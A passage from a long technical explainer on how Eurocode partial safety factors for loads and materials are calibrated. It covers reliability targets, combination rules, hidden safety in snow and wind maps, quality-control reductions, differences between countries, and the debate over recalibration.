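The Eurocode's factor for variable loads is 1.5, well below 1.95. The difference depends heavily on which load the committee assumes. Jacinto and colleagues calculate the factor for a wind load whose yearly maximum varies by 13%. Because extremes over long periods vary less than yearly ones, its 50-year maximum varies by only 9.3%, which gives a factor of 1.42. A factor of 1.5 corresponds to a 50-year variation of about 11%, or a yearly one of about 16%. Snow loads vary far more, and Nadolski and colleagues use yearly variations of 48–62% for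 central Europe. That range includes the yearly variation of 51% that corresponds to a 50-year variation of 20%.

This doesn't mean that roofs in snowy countries are dangerously weak, because the calculation assumes the characteristic load is accurate, while official load maps often overstate it and so add a hidden safety margin. The 1.5 didn't come from such a calculation either. Jacinto and colleagues point out that EN 1990 attributes its factors mainly to long experience of building.

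### Changing the target

The same formulas give the new factors when a committee raises or lowers the target. For the most important class of structures, the 50-year target is 4.3 instead of 3.8, which raises the strength factor in the example by 6%, the permanent-load factor by 3% and the variable-load factor by 10%. A structure that mostly carries its own weight would need about 9% more strength, and one that mostly carries snow about 16% more. The Eurocode's multiplier, K_FI, raises all harmful loads by 10% and does not change the strength factors, which is about right for the first structure but not enough for the second.

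*Safety Factors* (Sørensen and Toft, 2014), a background report for the international wind turbine standard, uses the method to lower partial factors. Wind turbine designers take their strength rules from building codes, but a collapsed turbine seldom hurts anyone, so its target can be lower. Lowering the target saves more material when the material is less predictable. Sørensen and Toft calculate that with an annual target of 3.5 instead of the Eurocode's 4.7, designers could cut the factor by 5% for a material that varies by 5%, such as steel, and by 13% for one that varies by 15%, such as concrete.

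### From one beam to a whole code

The design value method treats each variable separately, so it cannot show how evenly a set of partial factors works across real structures. Köhler illustrates this with a beam that carries its own weight and a single heavy load at midspan. The strength varies by 10%, the self-weight by 15% and the heavy load by 40%, and the target β is 4.2. For a 6-metre span, the true sensitivity factors give partial factors of 1.18 for strength, 1.10 for self-weight and 1.31 for the heavy load.

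Köhler finds another set of factors, 1.05, 1.34 and 1.44, that produces exactly the same beam. A larger load factor can always make up for a smaller strength factor, so a factor is right or wrong only in combination with the others.

The two sets no longer give the same β when the span changes. Doubling the span doubles the bending moment from the heavy load but quadruples the moment from self-weight, so self-weight causes most of the bending moment in a long beam. At a span of 20 metres, the first set gives a β of 4.0 and the second gives 4.2. A committee could hit the target exactly with a different set of factors for every span, but engineers would not want to use such a code.

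Köhler compares this with the older method of a single overall safety factor. To reach a β of 4.2 at a span of 6 metres, the beam's mean strength must be 2.5 times the mean load effect. The same ratio gives a β of 3.8 at 3 metres and 5.0 at 20 metres, so the short beam is more than 250 times as likely to fail as the long one. After choosing the best factors for a range of spans under each method, Köhler finds that the squared deviations from the target add up to 1.88 with the overall factor and 0.026 with partial factors.

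### The seven steps of calibration

The JCSS recommends a standard procedure for choosing factors for a whole code, which Faber and Sørensen describe in *Reliability based code calibration*. According to Köhler and colleagues, it became the basis for the corresponding part of ISO 2394. Sørensen (2002), in *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, gives the steps in detail:

1. Define which structures and which kinds of failure the code covers.
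2. Set the target, either from published recommendations or from the calculated reliability of structures that a proven older code produced.
3. Choose the format, including the number of factors, whether load factors may differ between materials, and how loads combine.
4. Select typical failure modes, assign a probability distribution to every variable, and estimate how often each kind of check occurs in practice.
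5. Choose a measure of how far the results are from the target.
6. Find the factors that minimise this distance.
7. Compare the results with engineering judgement and tradition, and settle the final values.

The usual measure of distance is

W = Σ wⱼ (βⱼ − β_target)²,

where βⱼ is the reliability index of the j-th typical member and wⱼ is its weight. The weights add up to one. To minimise W, the computer starts with a trial set of factors and sizes every member so that it only just passes the code's check. It then calculates the true β of each member with the full probability distributions, adds up the weighted squares, changes the factors slightly and starts again. The American team of 1980 minimised a similar sum but measured the distance in strength instead of β.

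Sørensen's example covers three materials, two variable loads and nine proportions of variable to permanent load, which gives 54 equally weighted cases. One factor has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise the computer could raise all the load factors and lower all the strength factors to match. Sørensen sets the factor for permanent load to 1.0 when the variable load dominates. The load models describe yearly maxima, so the targets are annual.

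| Variable | Coefficient of variation | Factor for β = 3.8 | Factor for β = 4.3 | Factor for β = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental load | 40% | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Imposed load (people, furniture) | 20% | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Steel | 5% | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Concrete | 15% | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Timber | 20% | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.45 |

Raising the target from 3.8 to 4.8 increases the factor for the environmental load by about a third but the factor for steel by less than 5%, because the optimisation adds most of the extra safety where the uncertainty is greatest.

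### Choices that the computer cannot make

The resulting factors depend on the weights, which are partly a matter of judgement. In *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023) weight materials using European production statistics, with 58% for concrete, 27% for steel, 10% for timber and 5% for masonry. For variable loads they had to rely on engineering judgement, and chose 60% for imposed loads, 30% for wind and 10% for snow. They expect the weight of snow to differ in warmer or colder climates, so a Norwegian committee and a Portuguese one could follow the same steps and arrive at different factors.

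Many sets of factors also fit almost equally well. When Formichi and colleagues raised the factor for permanent loads from 1.20 to 1.35, the best common factor for variable loads fell from 1.66 to 1.57. Small changes in the assumed distributions can therefore change the best set a lot. This weakens any claim that a calibrated factor is correct to two decimal places, but it also lets the committee choose familiar values in the last step without making the fit much worse. Formichi and colleagues doubt that engineers would accept their best factor for permanent loads, 1.10, and the American team had the same doubt about the same figure in 1980.

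Sørensen and Toft also describe a stepwise version, in which a committee first chooses the load factors from experience and preliminary calculations, then calibrates the strength factors for one material at a time. This lets the separate committees for steel, concrete and timber split the work. Sørensen warns that the whole set can become inconsistent if some factors come from tradition alone and others are calculated.

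*Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, a 2022 article, reports that researchers on the Eurocode committees for particular materials still don't generally use reliability-based calibration, probably because they find it too complex. The article describes the guidance in the JRC's background report as a clear improvement.

### What a shared factor costs

Sørensen writes that engineers want as few factors as possible for convenience, but a code needs many to make a wide range of structures both safe and economical. The Eurocodes use one factor of 1.5 for wind, snow and imposed loads. In the derivations above, a predictable wind load needed 1.42 and an unpredictable snow load needed 1.95. If both get 1.5, the structure that carries wind is a little stronger than necessary and the one that carries snow is too weak.

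Köhler and colleagues measured the effect on 810 combinations of materials and loads. With the Eurocode's factors, the β of the resulting designs had a standard deviation of 0.46. Recalibrating the load factors, with separate values for wind, snow and imposed loads, reduced the standard deviation to 0.24. Most of the remaining spread was between materials, whose factors the recalibration had left unchanged.

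Variation in β between buildings raises the average failure probability even if the average β is on target. Suppose that half of a country's buildings have a β of 3.3 and the other half 4.3. The average β is 3.8, but the average failure probability is 3.4 times the probability at 3.8, because the weaker half adds far more risk than the stronger half removes. If β followed a normal distribution around 3.8, a standard deviation of 0.46 would make the average failure probability nearly four times the intended one, and 0.24 would make it about one and a half times. The stronger buildings also use more material than the target requires.

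The squared distance doesn't reflect this, since it treats a β of 3.3 as no worse than one of 4.3. Nadolski and colleagues therefore also test a measure that penalises shortfalls more, counting a β that is 0.5 too low about four times as much as one that is 0.5 too high. Sørensen suggests setting a lower limit on β for each kind of failure, which would stop the optimisation from sacrificing a rare type of structure to improve the average.

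A committee can also make a factor vary without adding many new ones. Nadolski and colleagues calculate the factor for variable loads as

γ_Q = a + bχ,

where χ is the variable load's share of the total characteristic load. The committee calibrates a and b, and the factor rises as the unpredictable part of the load becomes more important. This idea has been in use before. Hungary's former national standard raised its snow factor from 1.40 to 1.75 in this way. The engineer has to do one more line of arithmetic, but a light steel roof gets more protection from snow than a heavy concrete one.

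### Load combination factors

The combination factor, ψ₀, reduces the less important of two variable loads, called the accompanying load. The design value method gives a rough value for ψ₀ by using a sensitivity factor of −0.28 for the accompanying load instead of −0.7. The design value of the variable load in the earlier example then falls from 1.95 to 1.32 times its characteristic value, so ψ₀ is 1.32 / 1.95 = 0.68.

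The Eurocode values that Köhler and colleagues use are 0.7 for imposed loads, 0.6 for wind and 0.5 for snow. Lower values for wind and snow make sense because the calculation still uses the largest load in 50 years, and the snow on a roof when a storm hits is usually less than that.

Permanent loads can get a similar reduction. If snow is the main threat to a roof, the roof is unlikely to be unusually heavy as well. With a sensitivity factor of −0.28, the partial factor for permanent load drops from 1.27 to 1.11, a reduction factor of 0.87. The Eurocodes use 0.85 for this reduction factor, written ξ.

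The second-generation EN 1990 offers three rules for combining a permanent load with a variable one, and each country has to choose. The simplest applies both full factors at once. Another requires two checks, one with the full permanent load and a reduced variable load, and one with a reduced permanent load and the full variable load. The last is similar but leaves the variable load out of the first check altogether. For two snow-covered roofs, each with a permanent load effect of 100, the required design strengths are:

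| Rule | Snow load effect of 100 | Snow load effect of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full factors on both loads | 1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 100 = 285 | 1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 10 = 150 |
| Two checks, one load reduced in each | 0.85 × 1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 100 = 265 | 1.35 × 100 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 10 = 142.5 |
| Two checks, no variable load in the first | 265 | 1.35 × 100 = 135 |

The choice of rule can therefore change the required strength by 7% for the snowy roof and by 10% for the heavy one, even with the same partial factors, so a committee has to calibrate the combination factors and the partial factors together. Köhler adds modification factors to the list, such as the one that lowers the strength of timber according to how long a load lasts and how damp the wood is.

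### Lower factors for better quality control

Since the factors grow with scatter, a manufacturer or builder who reduces the scatter can argue for a smaller factor. Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, calculate how much smaller. They treat quality control as a filter. Inspectors test samples from each batch and reject the batches that fail, so the accepted batches are more uniform than those produced. The calculation starts from what is known about the material before testing and weights every possible mean and scatter by the probability that such a batch would pass. This gives a narrower distribution for the accepted material.

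For a lognormal strength, the factor then shrinks by the ratio

r = exp[(0.8 × 3.8 − 1.645) × ΔV] ≈ exp(1.4 ΔV),

where ΔV is the reduction in the coefficient of variation. A drop from 20% to 15% gives an r of 1.07, so a factor of 1.5 becomes 1.40.

Bakeer and Jäger apply this to a vertically loaded wall, whose strength depends on the masonry units, the mortar and how straight the bricklayers build it.

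| Source of variation | Before control | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masonry units | 25% | 20% | 18% |
| Mortar | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Execution (off-centre loading) | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Strength of the wall | 20% | 16.5% | 15% |
| Partial factor | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.40 |

With a more cautious estimate of the scatter, at the upper limit of a 75% credibility interval, two rounds of control reduce the factor to 1.38 and save about 8% of the material. The saving is larger because the cautious estimate also assumes more scatter at the start. Even perfectly uniform mortar would reduce the factor by less than 1%. Mortar varies more than the masonry units do, but the wall's strength depends on it so weakly that it accounts for only about 5% of the variance.

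The calculation assumes that the factor of 1.5 was right for a wall built without these controls. If the committee already assumed ordinary quality control when it chose that factor, lowering the factor for the same control would count the benefit twice. Eurocode 2, the concrete code, avoids this ambiguity by stating which tolerance and execution classes its default factors are based on.

The second-generation edition, EN 1992-1-1:2023, also tells engineers how to lower its factors. Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, examine the method, which is in Annex A. The defaults for ordinary design are 1.5 for concrete, 1.15 for reinforcing steel, and 1.4 for shear in members without shear reinforcement. Engineers can use lower values if they know more about the materials, dimensions or design model, and if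 production meets strict quality requirements. The formula is

γ = exp(0.8 × 3.8 × V) / μ,

where V combines the variation from all sources and μ is the average ratio of the real strength to the strength calculated from characteristic or nominal values.

For shear, V is 13.7% and μ is 1.085, which reproduces the default factor of 1.40. These figures are for a slab with an effective depth of 200 millimetres, measured from its compressed face to the steel bars. Misplacing a bar by a centimetre matters less in a deeper member, so Annex A's figures for an effective depth of 800 millimetres reduce the factor to 1.32, which raises the calculated strength by about 6%.

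Even if workers placed every bar in the 200-millimetre slab perfectly, the factor would fall only to 1.29, because about 60% of the variance in shear strength comes from the design formula. Reducing that variance takes better research rather than more inspection.

Feiri and colleagues also found that Annex A can overstate reliability. They tested it on a strength that is the product of three normally distributed variables, with a partial factor of 1.60. Annex A's formula gives a β of 4.29, but a detailed simulation gives 3.57, which means the failure probability is 20 times as high as the formula implies. In a second example with less scatter, it was about 8 times as high.

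Most of the gap in the first example comes from the choice of distribution. If the three variables had been lognormal, the correct β would have been about 4.2, close to Annex A's answer. Strength is usually modelled as lognormal, so this is a severe test. But Annex A lists only means and coefficients of variation, not the distributions it assumes, so an engineer who relies on it to lower a factor may not notice the assumption. Feiri and colleagues consider the method useful for preliminary assessments and recommend a full probabilistic calculation when the answer has to be exact.

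## Do structures designed with the factors reach the target?

Structures designed with the factors come close to the target on average, but individual designs can miss it by a wide margin in either direction. Researchers disagree about whether the second-generation Eurocodes should have corrected this.

To test a code, researchers calculate β for a large set of members that only just pass its check. With the Eurocodes' default factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable loads, β should be about 3.8 over 50 years. Formichi quotes the JRC's background report as concluding that designs meet this target on average "with sufficient accuracy".

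### A test of 810 designs

The 810 combinations that Köhler and colleagues tested cover beams, masonry and foundations. They weighted each kind of member by how common it is, giving concrete beams in bending 40% of the weight. They repeated the test for all three combination rules in the new EN 1990.

| Combination rule | Average β | Failure probability at that β | Standard deviation of β |
|---|---|---|---|
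| Full factors on both loads | 3.74 | 1 in 11,000 | 0.46 |
| Two checks, one load reduced in each | 3.51 | 1 in 4,500 | 0.39 |
| Two checks, no variable load in the first | 3.48 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.37 |

Only the first rule comes close to 3.8, but it gives the most uneven results, with indices from 2.4 to 4.5. The weakest member has about a 1 in 120 chance of reaching its limit in 50 years, and the strongest about 1 in 290,000, although both only just satisfy the same code.

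The average β overstates how much worse the more even rules are, because weak members contribute most of the risk. Judging by the average β alone, failure is 2.7 times as likely under the third rule as under the first. If the indices are normally distributed with the standard deviations in the table, the average failure probability is about 1 in 2,900 under the first rule and 1 in 1,800 under the third, or 1.6 times as high. Both are well above the target of 1 in 14,000.

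In the recalibration that cut the standard deviation from 0.46 to 0.24, Köhler and colleagues arrived at a factor of 1.19 for permanent loads and a separate one for each variable load. For a member whose permanent and variable load effects are both 100, these factors would change the required strength as follows:

| Variable load | Current factor | Recalibrated factor | Current required strength | New required strength |
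|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and furniture | 1.5 | 1.60 | 285 | 279 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 | 285 | 313 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 | 285 | 354 |

The floor could be slightly weaker, but the snow-covered roof would need 24% more strength. If the snow load effect were three times the permanent one, as it might be on a light steel roof, the increase would be 41%. A heavy concrete roof, with a snow load effect only a tenth of the permanent one, would need 5% less strength.

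### The choice between the three rules

Croce, Formichi and Landi looked at 24 national annexes in *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*. Thirteen countries had chosen full factors on both loads, and five had chosen the two checks with one load reduced in each. Another five let the designer choose between these two rules, and one used the version that leaves the variable load out of the first check.

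The main argument for the two-check rules is that they keep β more even as the proportion of variable load changes. Croce and colleagues prefer full factors. They argue that a structure that mostly carries its own weight needs its reliability all the time, whereas one that mostly carries variable loads needs it only on the rare occasions when those loads are high. But β already reflects the chance of failure over the whole 50 years, however the load is spread over that time, so this is a weak reason to require a higher β for heavy structures.

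They object more strongly to the third rule, because it reduces reliability considerably when permanent loads dominate and they see only economic arguments in its favour. They also found that the second rule can bring β below the target, especially for materials whose strength varies a lot.

An earlier Nordic study of concrete, steel and laminated timber found that the three rules give quite different reliability. CEMBUREAU, the European cement association, and two other industry bodies commissioned a review from BRE, a British building research organisation. BRE concluded that all three rules should still reach the current targets if countries combine them with appropriate factors, whereas the results of Köhler and colleagues are for the default factors. The cement industry has an interest in the answer because the two-check rules save the most material in heavy structures.

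### Hidden safety in snow and wind maps

The tests so far assume that the characteristic loads in the code are accurate. Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, use "hidden safety" for the extra strength a structure has when the code overstates loads or understates strengths. Committees that kept the old load models and matched the old code's reliability carried this hidden safety into the new code without having to measure it.

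Köhler and colleagues did allow for hidden safety in strength. For example, they assumed that steel beams are on average 15% stronger in bending than the design formula predicts. They also set the characteristic strength of structural steel at 83% of the mean, which only about one specimen in 10,000 would fall below. This helps explain how steel can have a partial factor of just 1.00. But they did not allow for errors in national snow and wind maps.

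Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023), in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes accounting for biases*, included those errors for Germany. They compared the characteristic loads on the official maps with values calculated from weather records. The values from the records averaged 0.71 times the map values for snow and 0.83 times for wind, so the maps overstate snow loads by about 41% and wind pressures by about 20%.

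They then tested the default Eurocode factors, using full factors on both loads, and calculated the best factors in three ways: ignoring the bias in the maps, letting it vary from place to place, and applying the average bias everywhere.

| | Bias ignored | Bias varies by place | Average bias everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average β with today's factors | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.98 |
| Best factor for snow | 2.52 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
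| Best factor for wind | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| Best factor for imposed loads | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Best factor for permanent loads | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

When a snow map overstates the characteristic load, a lower factor gives the same design load. An accurate map would require a factor of 2.52. If the true characteristic load is only 0.71 times the map's value, the required factor is 2.52 × 0.71 = 1.79, almost exactly the 1.80 in the table.

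The second calculation gives higher factors because the maps do not overstate the load everywhere. With the distributions that Formichi and colleagues use, the German map would understate the characteristic wind pressure at about one place in five, and the snow load at about one in 60. A building in one of those places gets no extra safety from the map, and its owner could not tell this from the code.

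Accounting for the map's bias removes most of the apparent shortfall for snow. For a roof with equal permanent and snow load effects, the best factors require 27% more strength than today's if the map is accurate, but only 2–7% more if it has the German bias. A light roof with three times as much snow load would still need 11–19% more strength.

In *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (2025), the same three researchers report similar biases in several European countries. They conclude that Eurocode designs meet the target once the calculation includes the bias. They warn that leaving the bias out would lead to an "unjustified increase" in the factors, and so to more material and less sustainable buildings.

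This defence holds only while the maps overstate snow loads. If a country replaced its snow map with an accurate one and kept the factor of 1.5, its new roofs would be weaker. A changing climate could also alter the margin.

### Losing hidden safety by using better models

An engineer can also lose hidden safety by replacing the code's load model with a more accurate one. Teichgräber and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing the Eurocode's wind model with local wind measurements and wind-tunnel tests while keeping the Eurocode's partial factors. The Eurocode's model multiplies four quantities, which the engineer can replace separately or all at once.

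| Part of the wind model replaced | Average design value, compared with the Eurocode's | Average failure probability, compared with the Eurocode's |
|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure from the map | 80% | 1.08 times |
| Effect of terrain and height | 84% | 3.05 times |
| Effect of the structure's shape | 92% | 1.50 times |
| Effect of gusts and vibration | 100% | 0.80 times |
| All four | 62% | 4.22 times |

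Better information removes the overstated load, which makes structures weaker on average, but it also reduces the error at each site, which puts strength where it is needed. For the wind map, the two effects nearly cancel out. Replacing the map with site measurements cuts the average design value by a fifth but raises the failure probability by only 8%, because the map's errors vary so much from place to place. The code's rule for terrain and height is just as conservative on average, but its errors vary less, so replacing it saves less material and triples the failure probability.

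When engineers replace all four parts, raising the wind factor by 20%, from 1.5 to 1.8, returns the average failure probability to its original level. The average design value is still only 70% of the Eurocode's. Teichgräber and colleagues caution that these results are sensitive to the errors assumed for each model, which are hard to estimate because nobody knows the true loads.

### Why studies of the same code disagree

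Köhler and colleagues found an average β of 3.74, which is below the target, while Formichi and colleagues found 3.82 without map bias, which is above it. Both teams used the same partial factors and combination rule, so the difference must come from their other inputs, some of which are listed here.

| Input | Köhler and colleagues | Formichi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic strength of reinforcing steel, as a share of the mean | 93% | 85% |
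| Weight of concrete beams in bending | 40% | 48% |
| Weight of masonry | 12% | 5% |
| Weight of foundations | 12% | None |
| Variation of the largest snow load in 50 years | 20% | 22% |
| Variation of the largest wind pressure in 50 years | 14% | 16% |

Formichi and colleagues assumed more variable snow and wind, which lowers β, so something else must have raised their average. The most likely cause is reinforcing steel. They used tests of a common Italian type of bar, which had a mean strength of 528 newtons per square millimetre and a characteristic value of 450. The characteristic value is therefore 85% of the mean, compared with 93% in Köhler and colleagues' work, which makes the steel in a concrete beam about 9% stronger than Köhler and colleagues assumed. If strength and load together vary by about 20%, the stronger steel alone raises the beam's β by about 0.4, and such beams make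 up nearly half of the total weight in the average.

Studies of wind loads can disagree about which engineers need the larger safety factor. *Probability based calibration of pressure coefficients* reports that an annual target of 4.3 requires a wind factor of about 1.5 when engineers measure the pressures on a building in a wind tunnel, and about 1.8 when they take the pressures mainly from codes. Teichgräber and colleagues recommend 1.8 for engineers who use wind tunnels and local data, and keep 1.5 for those who follow the code. One reason for the difference is that Teichgräber and colleagues assume the code overstates wind loads, and use the resulting level of safety as their target.

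The calculated β also depends on the choice of distribution. Croce and colleagues calculated β for a two-storey steel frame using three common distributions for wind speed. The one with the heaviest upper tail gave a much lower β than the other two, even though the code, frame and partial factors were the same.

In *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang found that the best strength factor for one kind of concrete failure fell from 1.53 to 1.42 when they left out the uncertainty in calculating the forces inside a structure. Researchers don't agree on whether to include this uncertainty separately. Slobbe and colleagues therefore call all calibration studies, including their own, "somewhat arbitrary" until the profession agrees on a set of probability models.

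Even if everyone used the same inputs, the best factors would not be precise, because many combinations fit almost equally well. When Formichi and colleagues ignore the map bias and use one factor for all variable loads, the best value of that factor is 1.76 with a permanent-load factor of 1.10, 1.66 with 1.20, and 1.57 with 1.35. For a member whose permanent and variable load effects are both 100, these pairs give required strengths of 286, 286 and 292, so the choice of pair hardly matters. It matters much more if the variable load effect is only 25 and the permanent one is still 100, because the required strengths are then 154, 162 and 174.

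If the permanent-load factor stays at 1.35 and the German map bias is included, the best common factor for variable loads is 1.47 or 1.52, depending on how the calculation treats the bias. The current factor of 1.5 lies between these values, so the calculations give a committee little reason to change the average, though they still support using different factors for different loads.

### Differences between countries

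National choices make reliability vary even more. In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs selected by EU*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated β for beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls designed to the rules of 20 European countries. They considered five materials and the imposed loads for uses from homes to department stores.

For a typical proportion of variable load, the reliability indices ranged from 2.9, for a steel and concrete slab in a Latvian theatre, church or cinema, to 6.8, for a masonry wall in a British sports facility. These correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 540 and 1 in 190 billion. No one could check the second probability against experience, and it means only that the wall is far stronger than its load requires.

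The range reflects differences between materials as well as between countries, so it does not mean that British buildings are generally that much safer than Latvian ones. Markova and colleagues conclude that countries' choices have produced a generally good level of reliability and that members under the most common loads match the recommended indices. They also note that a whole structure is usually more reliable than one of its members.

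The exceptions that Markova and colleagues single out are worrying because they are composite, steel and timber members in buildings such as theatres, concert halls and sports halls, where a failure could hurt many people at once. The shortfalls are most common under the two-check combination rule. Part of the problem is that the Eurocode recommends a wide range of imposed loads for each use. If a country chooses the bottom of the range, structures can miss the target even with the recommended partial factors. Markova and colleagues ask CEN to narrow these ranges.

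### Concrete beams that fail in shear

An acceptable average can also hide a weak formula for one kind of failure. Slobbe and colleagues tested the first-generation Eurocode's formula for the shear strength of concrete members without shear reinforcement, which can fail when a diagonal crack opens near a support. They estimated the formula's error from 744 laboratory tests and calculated that reaching the annual target of 4.7 would require a factor of 1.80, rather than the code's 1.5.

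Slobbe and colleagues' results for other targets imply that members designed with the factor of 1.5 have an average annual β of about 4.1, which makes the failure probability about 16 times the intended one. Whether the factor is adequate depends heavily on the target, though. With the JCSS's annual target of 4.2 for ordinary structures, the formula would need a factor of about 1.55, close to the present value. Slobbe and colleagues also warn that most of the laboratory specimens were less than half a metre deep, so the tests may not represent the large members in real buildings and bridges.

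Improving the formula can help more than changing its safety factor. Slobbe and colleagues compared the Eurocode shear formula with one from the fib's Model Code 2010, which predicts the test results more accurately. After they calibrated both to the same target, the fib formula gave design strengths about 13% higher on average. The second-generation Eurocode for concrete replaces the purely empirical shear formula with one that has a clearer physical basis.

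### The dispute over recalibration

Meinen and Steenbergen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposed smaller changes than Köhler and colleagues did. They recommended a lower factor for self-weight where the material varies little, as with steel, and a slightly higher factor for wind and snow. Neither change would require new factors in the Eurocodes for individual materials, so the committees responsible for those codes would not have to start again.

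The JRC report considered a full recalibration, with a permanent-load factor of 1.20 and variable-load factors almost the same as those of Köhler and colleagues. In the passages Formichi quotes, the report gave three reasons for caution: the theoretical basis is open to question, the Eurocodes' track record shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. It described the existing factors of 1.35 and 1.5 as "a good and acceptable compromise".

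The first reason is a good one, since hidden safety alone can move the snow factor from 2.52 to 1.80. The second is harder to judge. Köhler and colleagues acknowledge that European countries have used the three combination rules for about 20 years and that nobody has reported more failures as a result. But structural failures are so rare that a difference of this size would be hard to see. Suppose a country has 100,000 members with an average age of ten years, and the calculated probabilities match real failure rates. At a β of 3.8, one or two members would have failed by now, and at 3.48 about five. Investigators would have to notice three or four extra failures among all those caused by mistakes in design and construction.

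The record is more informative about the weakest designs. Among 100,000 members with a β of 2.4, about 160 would have failed in the same time, and engineers would probably have noticed. The lack of such failures suggests that these designs are either uncommon or stronger than calculated, as one would expect from the snow maps.

Structures that are far too strong don't fail, so a good safety record doesn't disprove the complaint that reliability is uneven. Köhler and colleagues consider the scatter in reliability a more robust finding than the average, because the scatter depends less on the assumed models. They see this scatter as a major obstacle to sustainable construction.

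Hidden safety in the maps does not remove this unevenness. When Formichi and colleagues let the German bias vary from place to place, β averaged 3.57 for timber beams and 4.30 for masonry, so the timber beams were about 20 times as likely to fail. The gap was only slightly larger when they ignored the bias. Closing it would require changing the factors for individual materials, but most of the proposals concern loads. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a large set of designs, with averages that generally exceed the target but enough scatter that a significant share of designs fall short.

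The sides in this dispute overlap, since Köhler, Sørensen and Croce all co-wrote the JRC report. They broadly agree that the average reliability is acceptable and the spread is large, and disagree mainly about whether more even reliability is worth the disruption of introducing new factors.

The second-generation Eurocodes do not change the main load factors or the choice of combination rules. Countries that want to recalibrate their own factors can use a revised annex on reliability analysis and code calibration, with the JRC report as background. A country can therefore adopt separate factors for snow and wind in its national annex, but does not have to.

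The committee did correct one inconsistency, in the checks for structures that could tip or lift off a support. According to Formichi, the old permanent-load factors for these checks, 0.9 for helpful weight and 1.1 for harmful weight, had not followed the same calibration methods as the others. The new values are 1.15 and 1.35. A factor above one for helpful weight is not necessarily unsafe, because the check depends mainly on the ratio between it and the larger factor for harmful weight.

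Formichi illustrates the change with a beam that extends past one of its two supports, so a heavy load on the overhanging end could lift the beam off the other support. The designer had to anchor the beam once the variable load exceeded 47% of the permanent load under the old rule, and the new rule raises that limit to 63%.

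## What kind of probability is the target, and which failures does it leave out?

In the Eurocode, a β of 3.8 over 50 years means a notional failure probability of 1 in 14,000, which is used to calibrate codes and compare structures. It is not a forecast that one structure in 14,000 will collapse in that time. A note in BSI's *EN 1990:2002*, the British edition of the standard, describes failure probabilities as "only notional values that do not necessarily represent the actual failure rates". In *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System*, Calgaro and Gulvanessian, who helped to draft the standard, describe the limits on failure probability as mathematical tools and deny that they make any rate of tragedies acceptable.

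### Degrees of belief

*Annex D* of the JCSS's Probabilistic Model Code considers three ways to interpret a calculated failure probability. The most familiar is as a frequency. If 10,000 similar structures each have an annual failure probability of 1 in 100,000, about five should fail in 50 years. The JCSS rejects this interpretation for structural design because it would require a great deal of data on every load and strength, and loads and strengths that don't change over time. The data engineers have are mostly scarce and generic.

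We could also treat the calculation as a formal procedure whose numbers have no meaning outside it. A committee could combine any assumptions with any target, as long as the resulting structures were satisfactory. Suppose one code assumes that the example beam's margin has a standard deviation of 25 and requires a β of 3.2, while another assumes 32 and requires 2.5. Both need an average margin of 80, so they produce the same beam. Its calculated failure probability is about 1 in 1,500 under the first code and 1 in 160 under the second, but on the formal view the codes are equivalent.

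The JCSS sees advantages in the formal view but finds it hard to maintain. Under that view, engineers could not update a probability with measurements from a real structure, or weigh the cost of extra strength against expected losses. The cost-benefit analysis behind the JCSS's own targets multiplies failure probabilities by sums of money, which makes sense only if the probabilities represent how likely failure is.

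The JCSS therefore uses the Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly well-informed people should expect an event given what they know. The JCSS claims only that careful probabilities will be correct on average over a large number of decisions, provided the judgements behind them are not systematically optimistic or pessimistic. It considers calibration to common practice an adequate way to avoid such a bias.

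A degree of belief depends on what engineers know as well as on the structure. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, points out that once a structure exists, its resistance is a fixed but unknown number. Measuring the example beam's resistance would change the failure probability without changing the beam. If a test showed that the resistance was exactly 200, only the load would remain uncertain, and the probability would fall from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 20 million. If the test showed 160, the probability would rise to about 1 in 260.

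A common target would be useless if every engineer relied on personal beliefs. To prevent this, the JCSS uses distributions that reflect the judgement of a large group of experts and must not contradict the available data. As data accumulate, the results approach ordinary frequencies. But identifying the right type of distribution takes an unrealistic amount of data, so the JCSS wants engineers to use the same standard types. They can then rank two designs correctly even if both probabilities are ten times too high.

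### Failures outside the calculation

The JCSS sets its targets for structures "as designed (not as built)". These targets exclude failures due to human error, ignorance or non-structural causes. They assume that quality assurance, including supervision of design and construction, is in place to prevent gross errors. The Eurocode makes similar assumptions. BSI's text lists qualified designers, skilled builders, adequate supervision, the specified materials, adequate maintenance, and use of the structure as its designers intended.

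Thoft-Christensen defines a gross error as a major or fundamental mistake in planning, design, construction, use or maintenance that could cause a failure. Examples include using the wrong units, installing bars of half the required diameter, and putting a public library in a building designed as a home. The probability distribution already covers an unusually weak piece of ordinary steel, but after a gross error the distribution is wrong.

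Thoft-Christensen gives the example of a steel member with a mean strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre and a mean load effect of 230. Its β is 3.0 and its failure probability is about 1 in 800. If the builder mistakenly uses a weaker grade of steel with a mean strength of 280, β drops to 1.0 and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 6. If one member in 100 had the wrong steel, those members would account for more than half of all failures.

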